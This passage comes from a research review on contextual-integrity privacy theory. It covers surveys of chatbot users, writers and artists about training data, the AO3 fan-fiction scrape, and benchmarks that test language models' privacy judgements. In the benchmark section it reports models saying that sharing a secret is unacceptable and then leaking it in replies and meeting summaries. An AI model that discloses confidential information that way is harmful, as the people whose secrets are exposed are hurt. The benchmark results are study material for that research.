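A model with separate effects for recipient and purpose would find no effect of either here, even though the combination of the two determines every rating. Martin and Nissenbaum insist that the parameters depend on one another in this way. Tran and colleagues didn't test such combinations, and they acknowledge that doing so would have increased the risk of false positives. But opposite effects are very unlikely to have cancelled out across seven recipients and eight purposes, so averaging is at most part of the explanation.

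Tran and colleagues adapted their method from *Measuring Americans' Comfort With Research Uses of Their Social Media Data* (2021), in which Gilbert, Vitak and Shilton surveyed Facebook users. In that survey, respondents' comfort depended on the researcher's field, the type of content, the purpose and people's awareness of the collection. The method can therefore detect such effects, at least for data that people have had years to think about. This gives a reason to suspect that the vignettes or the subject matter influenced Tran and colleagues' results.

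A critic could argue that contextual integrity may not predict much if it can accommodate both a survey in which it matters who receives the data and one in which it doesn't. Supporters can reply that chatbots are too new to have settled norms, so people fall back on familiar safeguards such as anonymity. That is plausible, but it means that the theory currently offers developers little guidance about chats beyond those safeguards, which standard privacy handbooks already cover.

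Tran and colleagues present their result as support for the theory, because the details that mattered were transmission principles. That interpretation depends partly on how they classify those details. Removing names and addresses from a conversation arguably changes the type of information, in which case information type mattered too.

The willingness answers and the Facebook survey suggest that people more likely make distinctions the vignettes missed than apply only one rule. The survey is better evidence that users dislike having their chats passed on than that they don't care who gets them.

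### Facts about the present and predictions about the future

Two studies at the 2026 PrivaCI symposium looked at what AI does with data after collection. Alexis Shore Ingber and Nazanin Andalibi surveyed 598 people about information that AI produces, rather than information that people supply. They varied the type of information, the recipient and the "data distance", their term for how remote an AI output feels from the person it describes. A prediction about someone's distant future, for example, counts as more distant than an inference about their present state.

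Respondents found it more appropriate to pass on AI outputs about the present or near future than outputs about the distant future, especially when the outputs concerned identity or major life events. They also felt more ownership of outputs about the present or near future. None of the five standard parameters specifies the period an output is about, although an analyst could treat it as part of the information type.

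The finding is relevant to models trained on sleep recordings. A patient may accept software diagnosing a current sleep disorder from a recording, but object if a hospital passes on a prediction of dementia made from the same recording. The researchers framed the AI outputs around public-interest purposes because it is often unclear what an output is for. The results may therefore not carry over to commercial uses such as setting insurance premiums. The symposium report also gives no effect sizes, so readers can't tell whether time matters a lot or only slightly.

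Ece Gumusel and Madelyn Sanfilippo surveyed 500 people about 96 scenarios involving language models to test an approach that *Multiverse Privacy Theory for Contextual Risks in Complex User-AI Interactions* (2025) had proposed. The approach treats each privacy decision as branching into several possible outcomes, whose probabilities depend on the person and the situation. It estimates how likely a flow of information is to pose a low, medium or high risk, rather than classifying the flow as acceptable or unacceptable.

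In a survey of 500 people, perceived appropriateness was the strongest influence on how respondents evaluated privacy. Contextual integrity predicts this, since it defines privacy as the appropriate flow of information. The result is weaker support for the theory if respondents treated "appropriate" and "good for privacy" as near synonyms. The researchers also ran more than 1.2 million simulations, but these came from a model fitted to the survey answers, so they add no independent evidence.

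Gumusel and Sanfilippo found substantial differences between individuals as well as between contexts. The ratings in the ChatGPT survey also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 31 points. With an average below 38, that much variation requires some ratings above the midpoint. An average of 40 could mean that everyone mildly disapproves, or that a large minority approves and the rest object strongly. A developer would need to know which, because an opt-in could satisfy a divided population, but people who all mildly disapprove might prefer that the developer not use the data.

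### How could a survey test training directly?

Training was only one of eight purposes in the ChatGPT survey, and respondents got no explanation of it. In *Exploring Users' Contextual Privacy Perspectives to Support GenAI Governance* (2025), Frik, Alhaidary and colleagues planned a study that would focus more on it. Participants would imagine using a fictional AI tool called ProdigyHub for work or personal purposes. The scenarios would differ in the tool's purpose and in whether it used text, audio, images or video.

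Participants would then rate how concerned they would be about their privacy if ProdigyHub let them choose whether it trained on their data. They would answer separately for the prompts and files they supplied and for the outputs the tool generated. This separation is useful because a summary of someone's medical letter can reveal as much as the letter, even though the user didn't write the summary.

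The planned vignettes vary the choice people have over training, but not the training itself. They could show that having a choice reassures people, but not whether people without one consider the training appropriate. In a follow-up questionnaire, participants would say whether it is appropriate to scrape publicly available data for training, which would come closer to answering that question.

A more direct experiment would describe the same conversation to everyone and vary only what the company does with it. One group might read that the company deletes the conversation after answering, another that it keeps the conversation to improve its security, and a third that it uses the conversation to train a model. Some people in the third group could also read that the model might occasionally repeat a user's words. If ratings fell only in that subgroup, that would suggest people object to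 exposure. If ratings were already low for training without that risk, people would be objecting to something else, such as unpaid use of their words.

Trade-offs are harder to test this way. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025), which studies how many false alarms people will tolerate from a system that screens travellers, points out that conventional vignettes convey trade-offs badly and that a five-point scale is too coarse to separate neighbouring values. The same problems would arise in measuring how much more useful people think a chatbot would have to become to justify training on private conversations.

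### Confiding in a service that people distrust

The ChatGPT users generally doubted that their conversations would stay private, rating that statement 40 out of 100 on average. Yet 47% had asked ChatGPT for health advice, 35% had discussed their finances and 27% had sought mental health support. A sceptic would conclude that people complain about privacy in surveys but don't value it much in practice. Researchers call this apparent contradiction the privacy paradox.

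Group figures alone can't show how many individuals behave inconsistently, because the people who ask about their health may be the ones who trust the service. But they can show the minimum share of people who gave a related pair of answers. Since 82% considered chats sensitive and 47% had discussed health, at least 29% must have done both.

Even those people needn't be contradicting themselves. A person can accept telling ChatGPT about a rash but object to the company passing the conversation to an insurer, because these are different flows of information. Martin and Nissenbaum attribute much of the supposed paradox to broad survey questions, which leave out the particular circumstances that people's actions respond to.

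Another explanation is that people who care about privacy may still reasonably disclose information when they can't tell whether doing so will ever cause harm. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) describes an online field experiment designed to separate this rational response to unclear risks from temptation, and the results pointed to uncertainty. This explanation fits training particularly well, because nobody can tell a user how likely a model is to repeat a given conversation.

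*New study challenges assumptions about our attitudes to data privacy online*, the Oxford Faculty of Law's summary of the research, lists proposed remedies that include clearer information and rights that let people reconsider earlier decisions as risks change. Deleting a stored conversation would help people do this, but much less once a developer has trained a model on it.

Social pressure can also lead people to use technologies they disapprove of. In an experiment with 746 people, *Data Privacy and Pluralistic Ignorance* (Rader, 2023) found that people's choices about technologies that infer personal information depend partly on what they believe others do and think. If everyone privately dislikes a practice but assumes that everyone else accepts it, they may all keep using the service. A company that looked only at user numbers would then wrongly conclude that the practice fits people's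 norms.

Some people go along with companies' use of data because they feel that resisting it is pointless, a feeling called digital resignation. Shore Ingber and Andalibi were surprised to find that more resigned respondents judged flows of AI-generated information to be less appropriate. If resignation had made people more lenient, surveys would be a poor guide to what they think is fair.

This is a correlation, and it could arise because people who object strongly are the most likely to lose hope. Either way, the resigned respondents could still distinguish what ought to happen from what they could prevent. Ratings of appropriateness may therefore reveal objections that no longer show in people's behaviour.

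People's ratings can also reflect pressure, however. At the same symposium, Jake Chanenson and Marshini Chetty presented interviews with 19 American high school students about educational software. Most were comfortable with the collection of academic data, and they often assumed that any platform their school had chosen was safe. But about half felt uneasy about software that tracked their devices or behaviour. The students often had to use these products, so the researchers suggest that some of their apparent acceptance was compliance. A study of college athletes similarly raised the possibility that those who trust their coaches justify data sharing after the fact.

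Survey designers can reduce this problem by asking about approval and prediction separately. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) includes a questionnaire that does so. Participants see something that AI has inferred about them and report how comfortable they are with it. They then report, separately, whether they are surprised that a person or an app could have inferred it from their data. Participants who are uncomfortable but unsurprised may be resigned to such inferences.

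Such questions still capture only respondents' views. The ChatGPT survey asked people about "my ChatGPT data", but conversations about health, money and relationships usually involve other people too, and the survey didn't ask them. It also covered only people who had chosen to use a chatbot, so it left out those who had no dealings with an AI company until one trained on their work. Surveys of writers and artists do include such people.

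## What do writers and artists object to, and does a privacy theory cover it?

Someone who has never used a chatbot may still have written text that helped train one. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a survey of 212 members of the public and 76 practitioners (academics and industry professionals who work on AI). The question was whether AI companies "should be able to train models on publicly available data", such as social media posts, PDFs and YouTube videos, "without explicit informed consent". Among the public, 90% opposed this and 4% favoured it. Among practitioners, 64% opposed it and 31% favoured it.

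Loakman and Lin discuss these answers as views about copyright holders, but the question doesn't mention copyright or specify whose consent a company would need. The result shows broad opposition to taking public material without asking, but it reveals little about people's reasons.

The respondents were also volunteers, whom Loakman and Lin recruited through university email lists, social media and a survey-exchange site and encouraged to pass the survey on. Most were European, and 30% of the public group worked in technology outside AI. They may have been unusually pessimistic about AI, since only 10% of the public group expected it to benefit society in the long term, compared with 17% in a larger American survey by the Pew Research Center. The true figure for opposition could therefore be well below 90%, though sampling alone is unlikely to explain such a large majority.

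Writers' organisations are less united. The Authors Guild found almost universal opposition to training without permission when it surveyed 2,400 of its members in 2023. The Authors Alliance, which represents authors who write for the public benefit, told the US Copyright Office that most training is lawful and that licensing schemes wouldn't work.

### What the objections are about

Interviews bring out people's reasons better than yes-or-no questions do. Gero, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Creative Writers’ Attitudes on Writing as Training Data for Large Language Models*, interviewed 33 North American novelists, poets, essayists and fan fiction writers. Kyi, Mahuli and colleagues (2025), in *Governance of Generative AI in Creative Work*, interviewed 20 designers, writers and programmers about consent, credit and compensation, which campaigners call the "3 Cs". Neither group is large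 enough to show how common a view is.

Some objections concern the audience. The writers in Gero and colleagues' study wrote for human readers, and several couldn't say who the "reader" of a training dataset was. One had published work throughout a gender transition and was happy for people to read the old pieces online, where they could see the dates. But this writer feared that a model would strip out that background and that someone would use its output against transgender people, and payment wouldn't remove that objection.

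Almost all of Kyi and colleagues' interviewees wanted companies to ask them before training on their work, but they disagreed about credit. Some wanted it, while others thought they were too little known for it to matter, or that it belonged to their employer. A few didn't want their names attached to whatever strangers might generate, and one designer gave the example of images made by a far-right group. Credit is also hard to give in a useful form. A novelist told Gero and colleagues that nobody would read a list of 864,000 contributors.

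All 20 people Kyi and colleagues interviewed wanted compensation, though many employees thought their salary covered it while they kept the job. In Gero and colleagues' study, the people who made a living from their creative writing were the most likely to ask for money.

Payments to writers could be tiny. GPT-3, an early large language model, was trained on about 700 gigabytes of text. A novel of 100,000 words takes up about 0.6 megabytes, or roughly one part in 1.2 million of that text. If GPT-3's developer had divided a million dollars among the writers in proportion to the length of their work, the novelist would have received about 86 cents. One journalist in the study didn't want "a check for 23 cents".

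Books are worth far more as training data when combined, which is a reason for writers to negotiate collectively. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), Meta reportedly considered buying the publisher Simon & Schuster just for its books' value as training data. One writer suggested using grants or taxes to offset the disruption to the whole profession.

Interviewees in both studies worried about competition more as a future threat, and most thought that models couldn't yet replace them. A programmer told Kyi and colleagues that he would be much more reluctant to give permission if the tools became good enough to threaten his job prospects. Writers are now closer to that point, because *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports expert-level AI writing from models fine-tuned on high-quality books. A writer's permission from when models wrote badly is therefore weak evidence of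 what the same writer would accept today. Kyi and colleagues recommend asking people for permission again as the technology advances, without requiring developers to undo training that people had already agreed to.

### Who trains the model, and for what

Gero and colleagues added a question about what kind of organisation was training the model because early interviewees cared a great deal about it. Several writers would gladly contribute to a model that taught people to read. Many thought a large company should pay them but didn't expect a non-profit organisation to do the same. Professional writers were likely to want payment from either.

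The type of work matters too. A product designer told Kyi and colleagues that he didn't much care if a model trained on what he made for his job, but would be angry if it trained on his personal projects. People's reactions can also depend on how a model is used. In *Context, Consent, and Control*, an essay based on conversations with artists, archivists and policymakers, Salvaggio (2024) gives the example that people may welcome a tool that adjusts lighting to suit different skin tones, but be repelled by one that invents pictures of diverse people for advertisements.

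A survey of artists measured some of these differences. In *When Algorithms Meet Artists*, Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein (2025) analysed answers from 252 practising artists in the United States, mostly painters and photographers. The answers came from a survey of more than 400 artists that Lovato and colleagues reported in *Foregrounding Artist Opinions* (2024).

Of the 252 artists, 81% wanted companies to disclose their training data. About 20% would donate their work freely, and 22% wanted no payment but objected to for-profit use. If these two groups don't overlap, about 42% of the artists weren't asking for money. A developer that offered everyone a fee wouldn't give many of them what they wanted.

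Opinions about AI itself were also mixed. About 22% of the artists thought AI art models were both a threat to art workers and a positive development. Artists who had used such models were nearly three times as likely to hold this view as those who hadn't. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein suggest that experience leads to more nuanced views, but artists who already saw both sides may have been more willing to try the tools.

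### Is a novelist's complaint about privacy?

A novelist who wants to be paid for a book about dragons doesn't seem to be complaining about privacy. On a narrow reading of contextual integrity, such claims belong to the ethics of labour and property. Nissenbaum's 2009 book is about norms for the flow of "personal information", and the dragon novel isn't about a real person, so an analyst would have to leave the subject parameter blank.

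Other traditions already cover the novelist's claim. Kyi and colleagues trace the case for payment to the philosopher John Locke's view that people are entitled to the fruits of their labour. The case for credit comes from French law, which treats a work as personally connected to its author, and most countries now protect an author's right to be named. Some scholars describe training AI on artists' work without permission as labour theft.

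The narrow reading still covers some published writing, such as memoirs, which are about their authors and usually other people. One of Gero and colleagues' interviewees described a colleague whose non-fiction book included accounts of assault, and called the survival of those words in a model a "literal haunting". But the narrow reading does not cover poets who never expected to earn anything, write about nobody in particular, and still don't want a company to have their poems.

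A broader reading would apply the theory to a creative community's rules for sharing work, whether or not the work is about anyone. Mussgnug (2024), in *Technology as uncharted territory*, moves toward this reading by arguing that a context depends on best practices, standards of evidence and standards of excellence as well as informational norms. Mussgnug's examples come from mental health care and the measurement of poverty. An AI tool that diagnoses depression while ignoring how psychiatrists rule out other conditions can damage mental health care even if it leaks no data.

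Rules about credit and non-commercial reuse can serve as transmission principles, so they fit the theory more easily than rules about diagnosis do. A reading based on communities also fits the history of the 3 Cs, a phrase Monica Boţa-Moisin coined in 2017 to protect the cultural property of Indigenous peoples, whose designs may belong to a whole community.

The broader reading can describe most of the objections from the interviews, but it doesn't resolve all of them.

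| Objection | How the theory could express it | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The wrong audience | Recipient: human readers | Whether a model's users count as readers |
| No credit | Transmission principle: with the author's name attached | How to credit a million authors usefully |
| No pay | Transmission principle: purchase | The price |
| Someone else profits | Recipient and use: non-commercial only | How to divide any profits |
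| Competition from the model | Use, the proposed sixth parameter | Competition from models trained on other people's work |

The last row shows a limit of contextual integrity. An illustrator could still lose commissions to an image generator trained entirely on licensed pictures, none of them the illustrator's. Contextual integrity would not apply, because there would be no flow of the illustrator's work to evaluate. The illustrator may well deserve help, but the argument for it has to rest on something other than contextual integrity.

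A developer could also cite creative norms in favour of training. Writers learn from one another's books without asking permission, and the developer could argue that a model is one more reader. One novelist told Gero and colleagues that "all art inspires other art". Six of the 33 felt ambivalent or positive about training partly because they wanted others to be able to learn freely from their work.

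Many of the writers disagreed, because a person who borrows from a book has usually admired it and changes what they borrow in light of their own life. That difference is real, but the norm developed when only people could learn from books, so it doesn't clearly include or exclude models.

### Fan fiction from a public archive

Fan fiction is a good test case because its writers have strong sharing norms and don't expect to be paid. They write stories based on existing books, films and games, and give them away. According to *Fanfiction writers battle AI, one scrape at a time*, a 2025 Verge article, two of their most important unwritten rules are never to charge for a story and never to steal other people's work. Gero and colleagues cite research that found such norms highly consistent across fan communities, which enforce them internally.

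Many of these stories are on Archive of Our Own (AO3), a non-profit site run by fans. According to the Organization for Transformative Works' *AI and Data Scraping on the Archive*, staff learned that Common Crawl had copied stories from the site, and in December 2022 they added code to ask Common Crawl not to scrape it. They couldn't remove the stories it had already collected.

In April 2025 a user called nyuuzyou copied 12.6 million works from AO3 and uploaded them to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)* lists what each entry contained, including the full story, its author and its tags. Hugging Face disabled access after receiving a copyright takedown notice. According to Fanlore's *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, a page on a fan-written wiki, the uploader contested the notices.

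On the narrow reading, the scrape raises a privacy problem for only some authors. By itself, a story about a Star Wars character reveals nothing about a real person, but the dataset linked each story to its author's name or pseudonym. China blocks AO3, and some of the stories concern gay relationships or explicit sex. Anyone who connected a pseudonym to a real name could put the author at risk in some countries. Most of the anger wasn't about this risk, so on this reading the rest of the complaint would be about property and labour, not privacy.

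The dataset was taken offline over copyright, which supports treating the complaint as one about property. An owner can also give something away on conditions, and "free for readers, but not for companies" is an ordinary one.

The two accounts differ on whether payment would settle the complaint. Suppose an AI company offered every author on AO3 a fair fee and they all accepted. On the property account, that would settle it. But under fandom's own rule against payment, selling the stories would itself be a violation. Contextual integrity can explain this by treating that rule as a transmission principle. The broad reading therefore fits the fan writers' complaint better than the property account does, though the property account is a better fit for a novelist who depends on income from writing.

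The rule has exceptions, however. Johnson, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) note in *FICSIM* that many authors have turned their fan fiction into commercially successful books, sometimes by changing little more than the characters' names. An analyst would need to find out whether fans object to all commercial use or mainly to outsiders profiting from their community.

Fan writers borrow other people's characters without asking, but they can still consistently object when AI companies take their stories. According to research cited by Gero and colleagues, fan writers apply different norms to borrowing from a professional author and borrowing from another fan, because the balance of power is different. An AI company has more power than the unpaid amateurs whose stories it takes. The company could still dispute whether the norm is fair.

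Fan writers also differ in how strongly they feel. One told Gero and colleagues that it was hard to feel personally slighted when each contribution was so small. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study of queer artists, includes some who write fan fiction. Three of these writers gave their views on generative AI: two strongly disliked it and one was neutral. The researchers had invited people with positive or negative attitudes, but mostly critics volunteered.

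Johnson and colleagues wanted to test how well language models judge similarities between long stories, and they tried to use AO3 stories in a way that the writers would accept. The archive allows academics to collect descriptive data such as tags, but the researchers also asked each author for permission to use their stories. Authors could withdraw at any time, and anyone who wanted the dataset had to agree not to train models on it. The dataset contains 90 stories, compared with 12.6 million in the scrape.

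Even these requests led AO3 to temporarily suspend the researchers' account for spam. A member of AO3's support team had told them that they could contact writers by commenting on their stories, but the researchers posted the same introductory message each time, as their ethics approval required. After the suspension, they decided not to collect any more stories because they didn't want to add to the tension between fan writers and AI researchers.

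## Can language models measure privacy norms?

Asking people what they find acceptable takes time and money, and even the survey of ChatGPT users left many of its possible scenarios unrated. A language model could rate them all cheaply, along with thousands more about forum posts, clinic records and fan fiction. A developer with a reliable model could check every kind of data in its collection against privacy norms before training on it.

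Researchers use language models' privacy judgements in two ways. Some test whether a model's judgements match people's, which they treat as the correct answers, usually to learn whether an AI assistant will keep a secret. Others use a model in place of people and treat its answers as the result. The model is useful as a substitute only if someone has compared it with people on similar questions.

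### The right order at the wrong level

*Can LLMs Keep a Secret?* introduced ConfAIde, a set of tests in four tiers. In the first tier, models rate how sensitive people would consider ten types of information, such as social security numbers. In the second, they rate 98 information flows from −100 to 100, based on how much people would agree that each flow meets their privacy expectations. One version describes each flow in a sentence, and another turns it into a short story. Five crowdworkers rated each item, and the researchers treated their average rating as the right answer. These averages correlated at 0.85 with the results of Martin and Nissenbaum's earlier survey, which used the same questions.

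The researchers compared models with people mainly by correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. In an invented example of what correlation misses, people and a model rate five uses of a clinic's records from 0 to 100, where a rating above 50 means that the use is appropriate.

| Recipient and use | People | Model | Distance from the rater's own average |
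| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A specialist, for treatment | 80 | 100 | +34 for both |
| A university, for medical research | 60 | 80 | +14 for both |
| A software firm, to test a booking system | 45 | 65 | −1 for both |
| An AI company, to train a chatbot | 35 | 55 | −11 for both |
| An advertiser, to sell vitamins | 10 | 30 | −36 for both |

If p stands for people's ratings, m for the model's, and p̄ and m̄ for their averages, the correlation is

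r = Σ(p − p̄)(m − m̄) / √(Σ(p − p̄)² × Σ(m − m̄)²).

The formula for r uses only how far each rating is from that rater's own average. Those distances are the same for the model and for people here, so r is exactly 1. The model ranks every use correctly but rates each one 20 points too high, so it approves the software firm and the AI company, which people reject.

Something similar happened in ConfAIde's short stories.

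| Rater | Correlation with people | Average rating (−100 to 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | – | −39.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.76 | −57.7 |
| ChatGPT | 0.74 | −21.4 |
| InstructGPT | 0.75 | 11.0 |

The three models look equally good by correlation, but their averages differ by up to 69 points. InstructGPT leaned towards approving information flows that people leaned against, and GPT-4 was stricter than people.

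A researcher who knew the gap between a model's ratings and people's could subtract it if it stayed the same. GPT-4 rated information flows about 20 points lower than people did in the single sentences and 18 points lower in the stories, so one correction would have worked for both. But InstructGPT's ratings were 32 points too high in the sentences and 51 points too high in the stories. These models are now obsolete, but reporting only a correlation for a newer model still wouldn't show whether its gap is constant.

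In ConfAIde's third tier, one person knows another's secret and could help a third person by revealing it. GPT-4's correlation with people's judgments fell to 0.10 in this tier, but correlation is a poor measure when the majority gives the same answer to nearly every story. A majority of crowdworkers preferred disclosure in only 9 of the 270 stories. A model that always kept the secret would agree with the majority in 97% of them, but its correlation would be undefined because its answers would never vary.

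In the same tier, what models said was acceptable differed from what they did. ChatGPT gave the wrong answer in only 4% of cases when the researchers asked it directly whether it was acceptable to share the secret, but when it had to write the character's reply, it revealed the secret at least once in ten attempts in 93% of the stories. *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?* (2026) found a related gap in Llama 3.1 8B, which disclosed private information in 42.5% of scenarios although its internal activity distinguished appropriate flows from inappropriate ones. This is a problem for people who rely on an assistant, but less of one for researchers measuring norms, who need only the direct answer.

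### Who supplies the right answers?

ConfAIde took its answers for the first three tiers from crowdworkers, while *CI-Bench* (Cheng, Wan and colleagues, 2024) relied on experts, who were some of the paper's authors. CI-Bench has 44,100 test cases, which the researchers built from synthetic dialogues and emails in eight areas of life, including health care, finance and friendship. In a typical case, an assistant is leaving a restaurant review for its user, and an employee asks for the user's address. The model has to identify the parts of the information flow, choose the relevant norm, judge whether sharing would be appropriate, and write a reply.

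The researchers tested three sizes of Google's Gemini 1.0. All three were worse at identifying the recipient than at identifying the type of information. This is a serious weakness because, under contextual integrity, the recipient can determine whether sharing the information is appropriate. The smallest model, in the worst case, did little better than guessing when judging appropriateness. Larger models did better, and performance improved significantly when the researchers told the model which norm applied.

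Cheng and colleagues see that last result as a reason to give assistants clear guidelines. The result is less encouraging for measurement, because a researcher who wants to discover a norm can't start by telling the model what the norm is. The experts also disagreed about some cases, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no universally right answer.

Legislation is a third possible source of norms. In *GoldCoin*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2024) took theirs from the privacy rule of HIPAA, the main American law on medical records. They identified 269 provisions that permit a flow and 40 that forbid one, and had GPT-4 write a fictional case for each. They then trained four small open models on these cases and tested them on real American court cases.

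The models first had to decide whether HIPAA applied to each of 214 cases, half of which involved HIPAA. The best model was right in 99.5% of them. The models then had to decide whether the law permitted the flow in each of the 107 HIPAA cases. The most accurate model was right in 79.4% of them, but this overstates how well it did. Its macro F1 score, which gives permitted and forbidden flows equal weight, was only about 60 out of 100, so it must have done much worse on one group than the other.

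A statute is more definite than crowdworkers' judgments, but it covers fewer cases. HIPAA mainly governs health care providers, insurers and the companies that work for them, so it normally wouldn't apply to the public forum where the woman posted about lithium. A model that knew HIPAA perfectly would correctly answer "not applicable", and the developer would learn nothing about what the forum's members accept. Crowdworkers and experts could give an opinion on the post, though neither group necessarily includes anyone who uses such a forum.

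### How well do newer models agree with people?

*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested models several generations newer. In its generated scenarios, an AI agent reads a user's files and stored memories, then writes an email, a post or another message for the user. In total, 599 people compared 1,350 pairs of messages, marking whether each message leaked sensitive information and whether it left out something the task required.

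People often disagreed. Two annotators gave the same answer about a leak 78.4% of the time, but some of that agreement was luck. They called about 58% of messages leaks, so two people guessing at that rate would agree about 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.784 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or about 0.56, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

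The researchers also carefully labelled 60 messages themselves and compared four models' judgments with those labels. Each model judged each message twice, first from the message alone and then with what annotators had written about the other message in the pair.

| Judge of leaks | κ without human annotations | κ with annotations of the other message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.44 | 0.55 |
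| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Majority of the annotators | 0.62 | – |

GPT-5.5 alone scored close to the majority of annotators, and higher with some human guidance. With only 60 messages, a difference of a few hundredths means little, but the result shows that a strong model can agree with careful human judges about as well as a small panel of ordinary people can.

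The other three models did worse, and a larger model wasn't always better than a smaller one from the same company. The four models also disagreed with one another, so two developers who asked different models about the same flow would often get different verdicts. Giving the models human annotations reduced this disagreement, raising their average κ for leaks on new messages from 0.47 to 0.71.

Tamber and colleagues chose scenarios in which three other models all found that at least one message leaked information, so agreement might be higher on everyday flows of information. They conclude that a single model can't yet reliably assess these norms without people's help.

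*Distilling Human-Aligned Privacy Sensitivity Assessment from Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' ratings of how privacy-sensitive 250 texts were with 677 human ratings. Mistral Large 3 scored 0.716 for agreement with the average human rating, where 1 is perfect agreement, and a much smaller model trained to imitate it scored 0.737. The small model's agreement with individual annotators was lower, averaging 0.514, but the annotators agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.54.

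On these texts, the model's ratings were about as close to a typical person's as another person's would be. But it rated how private each text was with no recipient or purpose specified, and Martin and Nissenbaum had shown that people's judgments about sensitive information depend heavily on both. A model could identify the lithium post as highly sensitive and still fail to predict whether members would accept a search tool for patients.

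### The same flow in different words

Moving a comma in a prompt or reordering the answer options doesn't change the information flow being described, so it shouldn't change a model's rating of that flow. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2024), in *Investigating Privacy Bias in Training Data of Language Models*, tested whether it does, using a method called LLM-CI. They had models rate the acceptability of information flows on a five-point scale, using 6,912 vignettes about smart devices from an earlier survey. In one, a fitness tracker sends its owner's heart rate to the owner's doctor with the owner's consent. The researchers had no human ratings to compare with the models' ratings, so they could describe the models' ratings but not score them.

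One test used ten rephrasings of the question, written by ChatGPT, and shuffled the order of the five possible answers. The ratings from six open models varied significantly from one phrasing to another. OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini was much steadier, though its answers changed somewhat with the order of the options.

Their remedy is to ask many times and keep only stable answers:

1. Put each flow to the model in 11 wordings, each with three orderings of the scale, which makes 33 prompts.
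2. Drop the flow if fewer than 30 of the 33 prompts get a usable answer.
3. Record the most common answer if it reaches a chosen threshold, such as half or 67% of the responses.
4. Drop the flow if no answer does.

For all 6,912 flows, this takes 228,096 prompts per model. The researchers used a shorter version, with nine prompts per flow, for gpt-4o-mini.

The method removes a lot of noise, but a consistent model can still be wrong. The lenient model in the invented example would pass easily if its ratings were 20 points too generous in every wording. The method also discards flows when a model's answers change with the wording, which may include the ones that people dispute and that a developer most needs to understand.

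Closely related models also gave opposite stable answers. Two smaller models rated it strongly unacceptable for a fitness tracker to send heart rate data to the owner's immediate family in an emergency, while two larger ones rated it strongly acceptable. Compressing a model to use fewer computing resources reversed some answers about other scenarios. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu attribute such differences to the way developers optimise models, since these models had similar training data. A developer could therefore change the apparent norm even if people's views stayed the same.

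The models strongly favoured flows to which the owner had consented. They may have been right, since people in the earlier survey also cared about consent. But the preference may also come from the many privacy laws and policies in the models' training data, which emphasise consent too. A model could then repeat the official doctrine of notice and choice even where people expected something else.

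Researchers still take precautions against these effects. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) warns that small variations can change a model's judgements about norms. When Tamber and colleagues use a model to compare two messages, they show it the pair in both orders and average the scores, in case it favours one position. The steadiness of gpt-4o-mini gives some hope that stronger models are less affected, but researchers would have to check each new model.

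### Do these tests use the theory they cite?

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reviewed nine papers in 2025 that apply contextual integrity to language models, including the ConfAIde, CI-Bench and GoldCoin papers. They found that only CI-Bench kept the theory's definition of privacy as appropriate flow, while the other eight replaced it with a different idea of privacy. Some of the eight counted any leak of "private" information as a failure, which returns to the view of privacy as secrecy. Others rewarded a model for sharing as little as possible, or treated a breach of the law as a breach of privacy.

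All nine papers used a substitute for norms, such as statutes or crowdworkers' preferences. The review objects that legality and appropriateness can differ. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal, for example, but still violate the stranger's privacy. Two of the papers also left out some of the five parameters. ConfAIde's second tier specifies the information, the actor who collects it and the use, but not who provided it. Whether it is appropriate for a doctor to collect health information may depend on whether it came from the patient or from the patient's employer.

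None of the nine papers carried out a normative evaluation. A model that had only learned existing norms would reject a beneficial new practice along with a harmful one. None of the papers tested whether rewording or reordering changed the models' answers.

Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, agree that researchers often borrow the theory's vocabulary and neglect its principles. Their section on contextual integrity draws heavily on the 2025 review, however, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. They also found that more than three-quarters of 31 papers on protecting the prompts people send to language models proposed a single solution for every kind of use, although privacy norms differ between a medical question and a request to correct grammar.

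The criticised researchers can reasonably reply that some privacy failures are recognisable without working through three layers of normative questions. In ConfAIde's fourth tier, colleagues discuss a secret about someone who joins the meeting later, and a model then writes a summary for everyone. GPT-4 included the secret in 39% of its summaries, which is a failure under almost any theory of privacy. The paper also states that its researchers don't intend to decide what people should and shouldn't reveal.

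GoldCoin shows that borrowing the parameters can help too. Its largest model found the right provision of HIPAA in 53% of cases when it first identified the sender, recipient and other features of the flow, and in 44% when it skipped that step. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that partial uses of the theory can be valuable, but they want researchers to describe such work as inspired by contextual integrity, without claiming that it measures privacy as the theory defines it.

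These critics set a demanding standard, since any practical test needs a source for its answers. They suggest that academics, government and industry could deliberate about norms, but the results, like those of a survey, would be evidence about norms rather than the norms themselves. Their criticism matters most when somebody treats a test score as permission to use people's data. A test that exposes leaks can be useful even with imperfect labels, but a developer who relies on a model's approval to justify using patients' posts needs to know where that approval came from.

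### Models in place of respondents

Surveying more people reduces random error. If 1,000 people rated a single flow and their ratings varied as much as in the ChatGPT survey, the standard error of the average would be about one point (31 / √1,000). Asking one model 1,000 times also reduces random error, but the answers share the model's bias. If the model is 20 points too lenient, the average will still be about 20 points too high.

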